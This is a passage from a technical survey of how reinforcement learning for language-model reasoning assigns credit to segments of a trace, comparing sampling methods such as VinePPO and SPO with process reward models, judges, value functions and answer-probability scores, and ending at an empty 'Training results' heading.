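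Very long segments have more reliable scores but hide differences between the steps inside them, as when a 300-token segment contains both the slip and its correction. If the trace were cut into two 450-token segments, the first would raise the continuation value from 0.20 to 0.30, and training would reinforce the slip along with the discovery of the cycle. The second would raise it from 0.30 to 0.95, and the recheck would receive the same large score as the correction.

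#### The cost for a long trace

The running example has six segments and seven values to estimate, one at the start of the trace and one after each segment. At nine completions per value, this takes 63 completions, which is manageable for a 900-token trace. A 10,000-token trace cut every 150 tokens has 67 segments. Even if the observed outcome is used as the value at the end, the other 67 values require 603 completions.

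If each completion is about as long as the rest of the original trace, the average completion is roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy then has to write about 3 million tokens to score one trace, or 300 times the length of the trace itself. In general, a trace of T tokens cut every m tokens needs about

n · (T/m) · (T/2) = nT² / 2m

tokens of sampling. The cost grows with the square of the length because a longer trace has both more cuts and longer completions. For a group of eight such traces, the total is about 4,800 completions for a single problem.

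### VinePPO

The best-known method of this kind, *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), keeps PPO's training procedure but replaces its value function with sampling. It divides each output into reasoning steps using simple rules, such as splitting at line breaks. It then estimates the value at each boundary from nine completions and gives every token in a step the same advantage. The policy does not train on these completions.

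The experiments used two base models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), which first had supervised training on each benchmark's training problems. The benchmarks were GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. Every method trained on 64 outputs per question, not counting VinePPO's extra completions. The table gives accuracy on the test problems in per cent.

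| Model and benchmark | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO and reused them unchanged for VinePPO, so the two methods differ only in how they estimate values. VinePPO beats PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points, and for both models the gain is larger on the harder benchmark.

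The extra completions made each training step up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. Even so, on the same hardware, *VinePPO* reached PPO's best accuracy about 3 times faster with RhoMath and 1.5 times faster with DeepSeekMath, because it needed far fewer steps. It also needed no memory for a value function, which would have taken 112 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model.

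Accuracy rose with the number of completions per cut. For RhoMath on MATH, it was 19.9% with one, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. With one completion, each estimated value is either 0 or 1 and most individual scores are badly wrong, but accuracy was still higher than PPO's 18.1%. Sampling errors average to zero, so they tend to cancel over many traces, while a learned value function can keep erring in the same direction. Noisy scores can therefore be good enough for training even when they are too inaccurate to show which segment mattered in a particular trace.

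#### How well learned values rank steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues also examined why PPO's value function did worse, using DeepSeekMath on MATH. They treated the average of 256 completions as the true value at each step, though this average has a standard error of up to about 0.03. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the average. The value function's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70–90% of the time throughout training.

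These percentages somewhat overstate how accurate sampling is in general. If the true value is 0.5, nine completions cannot give an estimate within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Assuming the test used the default of nine, most of the steps must have had true values near 0 or 1, where sampling is most accurate.

A ranking test is more relevant to credit assignment. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest true value. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. The value function stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO identified the best step far more often.

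The value function nevertheless looked well trained by the standard measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in rewards across tasks. It may have predicted rewards well by recognizing which problems were easy, which does not help in choosing between five steps on the same problem. Its errors also grew towards the end of a trace. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied, so memorization helps less. VinePPO's errors shrank towards the end, as the outcome became more certain.

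Some learned value functions may still work. Kumar and colleagues argue that theirs avoids the problem because traces with tool calls have only a few boundaries and the text changes substantially at each one.

### Segment Policy Optimization

Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) uses the same definition of a segment's contribution but is designed to use fewer samples. Guo and colleagues developed two versions, SPO-chain for short traces and SPO-tree for long ones.

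SPO-chain takes nine independent completions at each boundary, as VinePPO does, but it cuts after every fifth cutpoint instead of at line breaks. It also applies a segment's advantage only to tokens with a probability below 0.9, on the grounds that the policy could have done something else at those points. The other tokens get no policy-gradient update. Guo and colleagues call this a probability mask.

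With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, SPO-chain reached 56.7%, compared with published results of 53.4% for VinePPO and 50.1% for PPO. GRPO reached 45.7% in Guo and colleagues' own implementation. SPO-chain also generated its training data faster than VinePPO because it sampled from fewer points. On MATH, with DeepSeekMath 7B, SPO-chain used far fewer segments than VinePPO and performed about as well.

Part of the gain over GRPO comes from the mask. Without it, SPO-chain's accuracy fell to 55.0%. Adding the mask to GRPO, which still gave the whole output a single score, raised accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. Segment scores therefore added 9.3 percentage points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Choosing which tokens to update seems to provide much of the gain that segment scores would otherwise provide, and it needs no extra completions.

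Guo and colleagues also varied segment length. Cutting after every second cutpoint was slightly better than cutting after every fifth, and cutting after every hundredth was much worse. The cutpoint rule also beat cutting at line breaks and cutting after a fixed number of tokens, even though it had the smallest sampling budget. These comparisons used a 1.1-billion-parameter model on short word problems, so the best segment length for a trace of thousands of tokens may be quite different.

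#### Sharing samples in a tree

SPO-tree reduces the waste in long traces by using the same completions to estimate values and train the policy. In the main version, the policy writes six opening segments for a problem, then six continuations of each opening, then six endings for each continuation, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 complete outputs. For long traces, the opening segments and continuations are 600 tokens each, and the endings run until the output is complete.

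A checker marks the 216 answers, and the program works backwards from those marks. The value of a segment is the average value of the segments that follow it, and its advantage is its value minus the average for the six alternatives written at the same point. If 18 of the 36 outputs that share an opening are correct, that opening has a value of 0.5. If the six openings average 0.4, its advantage is +0.1. The average of the six estimates the continuation value before the segment, so the advantage is still a change in continuation value.

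Sharing the early text saves tokens. If every complete output is 2,000 tokens long, the tree contains 6 × 600 + 36 × 600 + 216 × 800 = 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate outputs. The larger saving comes from being able to train on every segment with a nonzero advantage.

The estimates rest on different numbers of outputs, with 36 for an opening, six for a second segment and one for an ending. Guo and colleagues consider this reasonable because the outcome is more uncertain early on. The tree also makes only two cuts, after 600 and 1,200 tokens. In a 10,000-token trace, the remaining 8,800 tokens would form one segment with one score, which would bring back most of the original credit assignment problem. Avoiding this requires longer segments or more layers, and each additional layer of six multiplies the number of outputs by six.

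The long-trace experiments trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH using a single 80 GB A100 GPU, first with a limit of about 2,000 tokens per output and then 4,000. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 under three token limits at test time.

| Token limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

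SPO-tree's lead is 11.6 percentage points at the shortest limit and 0.8 at the longest. SPO-tree seems to have taught the model mainly to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is also how Guo and colleagues interpret the result. Other researchers trained DeepScaleR from the same base model, using GRPO with more data and a limit of up to 24,000 tokens. It shows the reverse pattern, scoring 53.8% at 2K and 87.8% at 32K. On the 2024 AIME, SPO-tree and GRPO had identical scores at 4K and at 32K.

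The GRPO baseline in this experiment did not use the probability mask. On GSM8K, adding the mask alone raised GRPO's score by 7.9 points, so the mask may account for some of SPO-tree's lead here too.

### What the estimates are valid for

If every completion runs to its end, the fraction that are correct is an unbiased estimate of the continuation value for the policy that generated them. Computing it requires no labels beyond the reference answer and no assumptions about what makes reasoning good. Sampling more completions makes the estimate more accurate, within the limits of the compute budget.

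Bulut pointed out that limiting the length of completions changes what the estimate measures, because later segments can then receive credit just for bringing the end within the token limit.

Zhang points out that restarting from a cut by feeding the text back into the model does not exactly resume the original computation, and that the difference can add noise to the scores. The recommended check is to repeat supposedly identical restarts and measure how much the results vary.

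Even a perfect estimate applies only to the policy that produced the completions, so it goes out of date as training changes the policy. VinePPO deals with this by drawing new completions from the current policy throughout training, which takes more compute each time.

Training on all 216 outputs for one problem at once could make the policy overfit to it, so SPO-tree spreads them over eight training iterations. By the later iterations, the advantages describe a slightly older policy. Guo and colleagues rely on PPO's clipping to keep training stable. Clipping limits how far an update can push a token's probability from its value at the time of sampling, but it does not correct outdated advantages.

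## Scorers trained as separate models

Sampling completions from every cut measures continuation value directly, but scoring one 10,000-token trace this way can take about 3 million tokens. A separate model trained beforehand on labelled examples can score a new trace in a single pass. The meaning of its scores depends on the labels, which range from keep-or-drop decisions on meeting transcripts to marks for logical correctness.

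### Token classifiers built for text compression

Some researchers borrow a scorer from text compression. In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to shorten prompts by deleting words. For training data, they gave GPT-4 meeting transcripts and told it to remove unimportant words, without changing, reordering or adding any, so that it could reconstruct the original as closely as possible. GPT-4 cut long transcripts too heavily, so they gave it pieces of at most 512 tokens. It also changed some words despite the instruction, so they used a matching program to align each compressed piece with its original and label every original word "preserve" or "discard". They then removed the 5% of examples with the most new words and the 10% with the worst alignment.

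A small encoder network learned to predict these labels. An encoder processes text in both directions, so the score for a word can depend on what comes after it. The loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(labelᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and p(labelᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label for word i. For each word, the network outputs the probability that the word should be preserved.

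When the classifier cut meeting transcripts to about a third of their length, GPT-3.5 answered 86.9% of questions correctly, compared with 87.8% from the full transcripts. Two earlier methods that chose words by information entropy reached at most 67.5%, with slightly longer compressed transcripts.

*Not All Tokens Matter* uses the same classifier to score tokens in reasoning traces and bases a length reward on the scores. Each score depends only on the output text, not on the problem or the reference answer. The paper nevertheless treats the score as a proxy for the information a token carries about the correct answer, and describes LLMLingua-2 as trained to preserve such information. But Pan and colleagues describe training it on GPT-4's decisions about which words a text could do without, with no answers involved. The score is therefore closer to a reader's rating of content than to the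 gain in the answer's log-probability. The paper also gives a proof that deleting low-scoring tokens hardly affects accuracy, but the proof assumes the claim in doubt, that those tokens carry almost no information about the answer.

*Not All Tokens Matter* checks the classifier on reasoning against hand labels for the tokens in 100 samples. Of the tokens the classifier marked as significant, 80% were also labelled significant by hand (precision). The classifier found 92% of the tokens labelled significant by hand (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.85.

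The annotators mainly marked numbers, formulas, essential action verbs and key derivation steps as significant, and linking words and fillers as insignificant. The check therefore measures agreement about content. It doesn't show whether the significant tokens contributed to the answer, because nobody tested whether deleting them changed the answer. The F1 score is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of tokens the annotators marked as significant. If it was 74%, a classifier that labeled every token significant would also score about 0.85.

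In the running example, these criteria would favour both the recheck in s6 and the slip in s3, because both consist largely of numbers and formulas. The "wait" that opens s4 would count as filler, although it may lead the policy to go back and correct the slip.

### Process reward models

A process reward model takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and usually outputs a number between 0 and 1. The standard loss is again cross-entropy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write it as

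loss = −Σₖ [yₖ log rₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − rₖ)]

where yₖ is the label for step k and rₖ is the model's output. They distinguish labels for the correctness of a step from labels for its continuation value. The same loss produces quite different scorers depending on which labels it receives.

When humans supply the labels, they read each step and mark whether it is correct. A model trained on these labels estimates the probability that a careful reader would approve of the step, so its score approximates logical correctness.

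Labels from sampled completions can teach the model continuation values instead. Suppose that yₖ is the result of a single completion after step k, 1 if it ends correctly and 0 if it does not. If the true continuation value is v, the expected loss is

−[v log r + (1 − v) log(1 − r)]

which is smallest when r = v. The model can therefore learn values between 0 and 1 from labels that are always 0 or 1. It does this by pooling results from similar traces, where direct sampling would need many completions from the same one. The pooling works less well if a small difference in the text has a large effect on the outcome. In the running example, one wrong remainder halves the chance of success.

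Such a model outputs a continuation value, not a significance score. A perfect model would output 0.60 after the discovery of the cycle in s2 and 0.95 after the recheck in s6. Using these values as significance scores would rank the useless recheck above the key discovery. To get a segment's contribution, the developer has to subtract the output after the previous segment, which gives +0.40 for s2 and 0 for s6. The subtraction combines the errors of two predictions, as it does with sampled estimates.

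A common rule marks a step as correct if at least one of eight completions succeeds. This distorts the scores further, because the model learns 1 − (1 − v)⁸ instead of v. The restatement in s1 gets 0.83, even though v is only 0.20 after it.

#### Cheaper labels

Both kinds of label take a lot of resources to produce, and researchers have found several ways to use fewer. OmegaPRM, one of the models that Liu and colleagues survey, uses binary search to find the first error in a solution. It samples completions from the middle. If some succeed, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. A solution with 67 segments then needs completions from about seven points instead of 67. The search finds one error per solution and gives no separate value for the other segments.

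ImplicitPRM avoids step labels altogether. It trains a language model on whole solutions labelled right or wrong, and scores each step by how much more probable that training has made it:

score of step k = β · log [π_trained(step k | earlier text) / π_reference(step k | earlier text)]

Here β is a scaling constant and π_reference is the model before this training. The training needs only outcome labels, so a developer could keep retraining the scorer as the policy changes.

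#### Finding the first error

The usual test for a process reward model is whether it can find the first wrong step in a solution. In the comparison by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues described earlier, models trained on human labels did this best, but averaged only 56.5 out of 100.

Even a perfect result on this test would leave much of the problem unsolved for reasoning models. The first error in the running example is s3, and the policy corrects it in the next segment. A useful scorer has to detect the correction and account for the later segments building on the corrected result. ReasonFlux-PRM is meant to handle long traces of this kind by combining scores for the quality and coherence of individual steps with a score for the overall strategy.

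Scores can also depend on a step's length, regardless of what the step contributes. CoLD counters this length bias with an explicit length penalty and a learned estimate of the bias. When scores are used to shorten traces, a scorer that favours long steps would protect wordy segments from a length penalty.

According to Liu and colleagues, process reward models are often better than whole-answer reward models at choosing among finished solutions. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores can be easier to exploit and outcome rewards sometimes work better. They also conclude that a scorer's accuracy on labelled steps may not predict how useful it is in training.

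### Judges, and why correct steps can be useless

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model, called a judge, to score each step. The judge receives the problem, the reasoning trace and sometimes the reference answer. It writes a critique and scores the steps, and a program extracts the scores from its output. An off-the-shelf judge needs no step labels or further training. Other judges are trained for the task, either by imitating a stronger model's critiques or by reinforcement learning.

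Judges vary in how they reach a score. GenRM, which checks solutions to mathematical problems, writes out its reasoning and then uses the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" as the score. GenPRM writes and runs code to check a step. In the comparisons that Liu and colleagues review, models that write a critique typically beat models of the same origin that output only a number, especially at selecting answers. A judge's accuracy is closely related to how well the underlying model reasons about mathematics and code, so a weak model is unlikely to reliably judge problems it cannot solve.

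Most of these judges check correctness, but a segment can be correct without being significant. A judge can assess correctness from the problem, the segment and the earlier text, whereas significance also depends on what the policy would have done without the segment. For example, a judge would be right to mark the recheck in s6 as correct, although the policy is equally likely to succeed without it.

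A correct segment can even lower the policy's chance of success. Suppose that after s1 the policy had started to multiply out the powers of 7, getting 49, 343 and 2,401. Each product is correct, but the policy must now get 96 more multiplications right or change its approach. Its chance of success could easily fall below 0.20, in which case a scorer of continuation value would give the segment a negative score, even though a judge of correctness would approve it.

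One remedy is to train the judge on sampled completions, as StepWiser does, to score each chunk of reasoning by the relative change in the success rate. On this measure, s2 and s4 would score equally because each triples the chance of success, and s6 would score 0. Another is to give the judge written criteria, including whether a step adds anything new. However, the judge still has to decide from the text alone what the policy needed, which the readers in the experiment by Levy and colleagues found very difficult.

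### Segment rewards from preferences between whole responses

Labels for whole responses are much easier to collect than labels for steps. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used whole-response labels to train a reward model for segments. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots to write responses that people prefer. Their training data were pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled in each pair.

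The method starts a new segment wherever the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a fixed cutoff. The segments are mostly phrases, with up to about twenty tokens. The reward model gives each segment a score, and the average over the T segments becomes the score of the whole response:

e(response) = (1/T) Σₖ r(segment k)

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as the preferred response pulls ahead of the other:

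loss = −log σ(e(preferred) − e(rejected))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the difference into a probability. The segment scores approximate each phrase's contribution to human preference, although nobody rates a phrase directly.

A single pair gives very little information about individual segments. Three segments with scores of 1, 0 and −1 have the same average as three with scores of 0, so the loss is the same for both. The model has to learn which phrases matter from patterns across many pairs. Averaging is also an assumption about how segments combine, and Yin and colleagues note that other datasets may need a different rule.

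They tested the method on three chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows results for Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The first column is a win rate adjusted for response length.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
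| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 7.58 |

Segments also did best with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, although their lead over tokens was smaller on all three benchmarks. When the researchers used a reward model trained on whole responses to score segments, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 14.4%, below its level before training. A model that scores complete responses well may therefore be useless for scoring their parts.

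The results depend heavily on how the scores are normalized. Typical segment scores vary with position in the response, so Yin and colleagues fit the mean and standard deviation as functions of position and use them to normalize each score. Without normalization, the AlpacaEval win rate was 19.6%, well below the result for whole-response rewards.

The researchers also show an example in which the model gives low scores to repeated sentences, which is encouraging for removing redundant text. But they tested on chat, where a good phrase often improves a response by itself. In mathematics, a segment's value depends more on the text around it, so the averaging assumption may fit less well.

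### Value functions at segment boundaries

Like a process reward model with sampled labels, a value function predicts the continuation value, but it learns from the policy's own outcomes during reinforcement learning and needs no separate step labels. PPO's value function makes a prediction at every token, and in the *VinePPO* experiments it ranked alternative steps poorly. Two newer methods use predictions mainly at the boundaries between segments.

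Both use generalized advantage estimation, which combines several changes in predicted value. Let δₖ be the change across segment k, with the outcome reward taking the place of the prediction at the end of the trace. The advantage of segment k is

Aₖ = δₖ + λδₖ₊₁ + λ²δₖ₊₂ + …

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. If λ is 0, only the segment's own change in value counts. If λ is 1, the sum reduces to the outcome reward minus the value before the segment. This relies less on the predictions but gives the segment credit for everything that happens later.

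With accurate values and the final answer counted as part of s6, the slip in s3 has an advantage of −0.30 when λ is 0 and +0.40 when λ is 1. The advantage becomes positive once λ exceeds about 0.47, because the slip receives credit for the later correction. A high λ protects training from bad predictions, but it also makes the scores a poorer measure of each segment's own contribution.

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the value function only at segment boundaries. It places these boundaries at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, so segments average only about three tokens, far shorter than what most people would call a reasoning step. The loss is the mean squared error between the predicted value and a target return, which is the segment's advantage plus the current prediction. Every token in a segment gets the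 same advantage.

They trained vision-language models on geometry problems with diagrams and tested them on six benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.9% with their method, 46.0% with GRPO and 42.4% with PPO. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.2% with their method, 38.0% with GRPO and 31.2% with PPO. PPO barely improved the smaller model, so the margin over GRPO is more informative than the margin over PPO.

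It is hard to tell how much of this margin comes from the value function, because changing either of two other parts of the method puts it behind GRPO. On the geometry test with the larger model, the full method scored 52.8% and GRPO scored 51.6%. Cutting segments at line breaks lowered the method's score to 41.6%. The method also limits the size of each update based on policy changes over whole segments, and measuring those changes token by token lowered the score to 47.9%. Gao and colleagues report a lower and steadier value loss than for a PPO variant with predictions at every token, but the two losses cover different positions, so they are not directly comparable.

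Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, change only how PPO combines the predictions. They start a new segment at any token with a probability below 0.2, and compute the advantage of each token as

Aₜ = δₜ + λₜAₜ₊₁

where λₜ is 1 within a segment and a smaller fixed λ where the next token begins a new one. Suppose that the predictions across s3 run 0.60, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30. The changes are +0.15, −0.30 and −0.15, which add up to −0.30 whatever the two middle predictions are. Errors inside later segments therefore cancel, although the prediction at the token itself still affects its advantage.

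Gong and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on its bias. For segments of M tokens in an output of T tokens, the bound on the first token's advantage is

α · exp(T/β) · [1 + (1 − λ) / (exp(M/β) − λ)]

The constants α and β describe the value function's errors, which the proof allows to grow exponentially with distance from the end. Longer segments make the second term in the brackets smaller, but the first term remains because it comes from the error in the starting prediction. The proof also assumes equal segments, and in preliminary experiments equal segments did not make training more sample-efficient. The theory therefore explains why using fewer predictions could help, but not why low-probability tokens make good segment boundaries.

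The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The method averaged 41.0%, against 38.9% for the best PPO baseline and 38.1% for GRPO. It also beat GRPO and standard PPO in mathematics with 4- and 14-billion-parameter models, and in programming and science with a 4-billion-parameter model.

Gong and colleagues also compared the advantages with values from sampling, which bears more directly on significance. They ran 32 completions from the start and end of each segment they took from the traces, and used the difference in success rate as the reference. Their method correlated with this reference better than ordinary generalized advantage estimation did at any λ they tried. The reference gives every token in a segment the same value, which may favour an estimator built around segments. Still, across the methods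 they trained, higher correlation went with higher final accuracy, so the correlation seems to measure something that matters for training.

### Costs and transfer

| Scorer | Labels | Work to score a trace | What the score approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression classifier | GPT-4's deletions | One pass through a small encoder | A reader's rating of content |
| Process reward model, human labels | A human mark for each step | One pass through a language model | Logical correctness |
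| Process reward model, sampled labels | Completions from many cuts | One pass through a language model | Continuation value |
| Language-model judge | None if used off the shelf | A written critique | Usually logical correctness |
| Preference-based segment model | Choices between whole responses | One pass through a language model | Contribution to human preference |
| Value function | Outcome rewards during training | One pass, plus continual training | Continuation value |

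Human step labels are the most expensive, because someone has to follow the reasoning closely enough to find its mistakes. Sampled labels replace this work with computation, and the developer can reuse them for many training runs. Value functions avoid the labelling stage but use memory and compute throughout training.

Judges are easy to set up but expensive to run. If a developer calls a judge separately for each of the 67 segments in a 10,000-token trace, and includes all the earlier text each time, the judge processes about 340,000 input tokens in total. Marking all the segments in one call avoids most of this repetition, but the judge has to keep track of the whole trace at once. Even the separate calls use far fewer tokens than the 3 million needed for sampling, although a judge may be much larger than the policy and cost more per token.

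Separately trained scorers transfer unevenly beyond mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that many reward models, especially those that output only a number, become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. The compression classifier was trained on text from meetings, so it has to transfer to mathematics. The gains in programming and science suggest that value functions adapt more easily, because they learn from outcomes in the new domain, but they still need a reward there.

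A scorer can also fail to transfer from one policy to another, even on the same problems. Pan, Liang and Lin point out that a vocabulary of size |V| allows |V|ᴴ different texts of H tokens, so no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A slightly reworded text was probably not in the training set, and its score can differ substantially from the original's even though the reasoning is the same.

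## Scores computed from the policy's own probabilities and gradients

Segment scores can also come from the policy itself. A program can append the reference answer to a partial trace and compute the probability the policy assigns to it, or mask a segment and measure how much the policy's answer changes. Neither method needs a second model or sampled completions, but it is less clear how closely the scores track a segment's contribution to success.

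### Answer log-probability gain

Let ℓₖ be the log-probability that the policy gives the reference answer after the first k segments, averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

ℓₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ log π(answer tokenⱼ | prompt, s₁ … sₖ, earlier answer tokens)

The program feeds in the reference answer one token at a time and records the probability of each token, whatever the policy would have written itself. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. As before, the plain gain of segment k is the change in this score:

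gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁

A second version gives credit only when a segment beats the best earlier score:

g⁺ₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − max(ℓ₀, …, ℓₖ₋₁))

The table applies both versions to the running example. The first set of gains assumes a forced answer is correct exactly as often as a full continuation. The second uses the forced-answer probabilities from the earlier comparison of definitions.

| Segment | Continuation value | Plain gain | Best-so-far gain | Forced-answer probability | Plain gain | Best-so-far gain |
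|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, restatement | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, cycle | 0.60 | +1.10 | 1.10 | 0.30 | +0.41 | 0.41 |
| s3, slip | 0.30 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.05 | −1.79 | 0 |
| s4, correction | 0.90 | +1.10 | 0.41 | 0.50 | +2.30 | 0.51 |
| s5, conclusion | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.99 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| s6, recheck | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Plain gain is a difference in log probability, so it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities before and after a segment. In the first set, s2 and s4 have the same plain gain because each triples the probability. The plain gains add up to the final ℓ minus ℓ₀, while the best-so-far gains add up to the highest ℓ anywhere in the trace minus ℓ₀.

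The second version guards against giving extra credit for recovering from a slip. If a method ignored negative gains, s2 and s4 would together earn 2.20 in the first set, which is 0.69 more than if the slip had never happened. Under the best-so-far rule, the correction earns only what it adds beyond the level s2 reached. But the rule also gives both the harmful slip and the harmless recheck a score of 0. The step-penalty method that Li and colleagues tested on five mathematics benchmarks uses both versions, with the best-so-far gain as a reward and the plain gain to decide where to apply the length penalty.

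The two sets of gains differ because a forced answer leaves no room for further reasoning. *RREDCoT* makes this explicit by splitting the continuation value into two parts:

V = (chance of answering now and being right) + (chance of reasoning further and being right later)

A good plan raises the second part well before it helps the policy answer immediately, so scoring by forced answers gives the discovery in s2 less credit than the conclusion in s5.

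The forced-answer probability can also be higher than the continuation value, for example when the policy would guess the right answer early but then reasons its way to a wrong one.

### Rewarding the best answer probability in a trace

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the best-so-far gain as a training reward in *Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning*. In a revised version, *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they also compared answer probabilities with sampled continuation values. They took 225 intermediate points from 84 school word problems and ran 32 continuations from each point. The rank correlation between ℓₖ and the success rate was 0.62, compared with 0.25 for the point's relative position in the trace.

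This test measures the level of ℓ, but the reward depends on changes in ℓ. The test averaged fewer than three points per problem, so much of the correlation could come from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. PPO's value function could do that too, yet it ranked alternative steps poorly in the *VinePPO* experiments. Subtracting ℓ₀ barely changed the correlation, so the correlation doesn't just reflect how easy the answer was to guess at the start.

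During training, the model is prompted to number its steps, and each step becomes a segment. The full method combines the gain with rewards for a correct answer and the right format, plus a small amount of imitation of the model's own correct outputs.

Wang and colleagues calculate the gains step by step, but their main method gives every reasoning token in a trace the same advantage. To compute it, the method adds up the gains in the trace and compares the total with those of the other traces in the group. All the traces in a group share a prompt, so they also share ℓ₀. The advantage therefore depends only on the highest answer probability that each trace reaches at any step boundary.

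They also tested a variant that divides the same total among the steps. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over four text benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1 |
| Answer log-probability at the end of the trace | 60.5 |
| Best-so-far total | 63.0 |
| Correct answer | 63.9 |
| Correct answer and best-so-far total, divided among steps | 64.4 |
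| Correct answer and best-so-far total, same for all reasoning tokens | 64.9 |
| Full method, with imitation | 65.1 |

Replacing the outcome reward with the best-so-far total lowered scores, while using both together raised them by one percentage point. Dividing the total among the steps scored half a point lower than spreading it evenly. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small may be noise. The results give some support for using answer probability as an extra reward for whole traces, but they don't show that it identifies the segments that matter.

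When trained on one dataset at a time, the full method beat GRPO on all eight, by 2.2 points on GSM8K, 2.5 on MATH and as much as 11 on science questions. In a short timing test, the extra scoring increased training time by only about 7%.

### *RREDCoT*: adding a reference solution

*RREDCoT* tries to credit plans earlier by using a full reference solution as well as the answer. It first cuts the trace at newlines and other generic markers, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until a set number remain. The remaining cuts tend to separate stretches of text in which the policy had real alternatives. A final step makes entropy more even across the segments.

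The score of segment k has one term for answering now and one for reasoning further:

score of k = [p(answer | s₁ … sₖ) − p(answer | s₁ … sₖ₋₁)] + [p(solution | s₁ … sₖ) − p(solution | s₁ … sₖ₋₁)]

The second term stands in for all the ways the policy might go on to succeed. If the reference solution uses the cycle of remainders, finding that cycle in s2 makes the solution's text much easier to predict, so s2 receives credit before the policy can state the answer.

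A 100-token solution in which every token has a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the second term would almost vanish in raw probabilities. The paper's formula uses raw probabilities, but its account of training refers to sums in log space, where the second term would matter.

#### Bias

With a single reference solution u*, the estimate of the second part leaves out every other route to success:

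bias = −Σ (probability of another solution) × (its reward), summed over all solutions except u*

Rewards are not negative, so the bias is negative or zero, and the method underestimates the continuation value. This does little harm if other good solutions become more or less likely together with the reference solution, because the estimate then mostly rises and falls when the true value does. The paper calls this a safe assumption for mathematics, but says the scores could be "nonsensical" if a problem has several very different solutions.

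The running example has two routes to the answer, one in s2 and one in s6. If the reference solution uses the route in s6, where 7² leaves a remainder of −1, then finding the cycle in s2 could make that solution less likely and get a negative score, while the redundant recheck in s6 could get a positive one.

#### Comparison with sampled values

In the credit assignment survey, Zhang recommends checking proxies of this kind against continuations or interventions. *RREDCoT* does so using one trace from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The researchers cut each trace into at most 40 segments and sampled 20 completions from every cut, which took about 80 GPU-hours, compared with about 0.3 GPU-hours to compute the *RREDCoT* scores.

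They also computed two scores that don't use the reference answer. The leave-one-out score measures how much a segment helps predict the text that follows it. The gradient score measures how sensitive the probability of the model's own text is to small changes in the segment's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model). The two scores correlated strongly. *RREDCoT*'s scores were closer to the sampled values, especially towards the end of the traces.

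The paper concludes that scores computed without the correct answer measure something other than credit. This is plausible, but only *RREDCoT* used the correct answer, while the other scores measured effects on later text in general. The test therefore doesn't show how well leave-one-out would do if it measured the effect on the correct answer.

In the same data, the standard deviation of the estimated values fell below 0.1 after about five completions. For a true value of 0.5, five completions would give a standard deviation of about 0.22, so most of the values must have been close to 0 or 1. The length limit cut off many completions that would have reached the right answer, which biases sampled values downwards too.

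#### Training results

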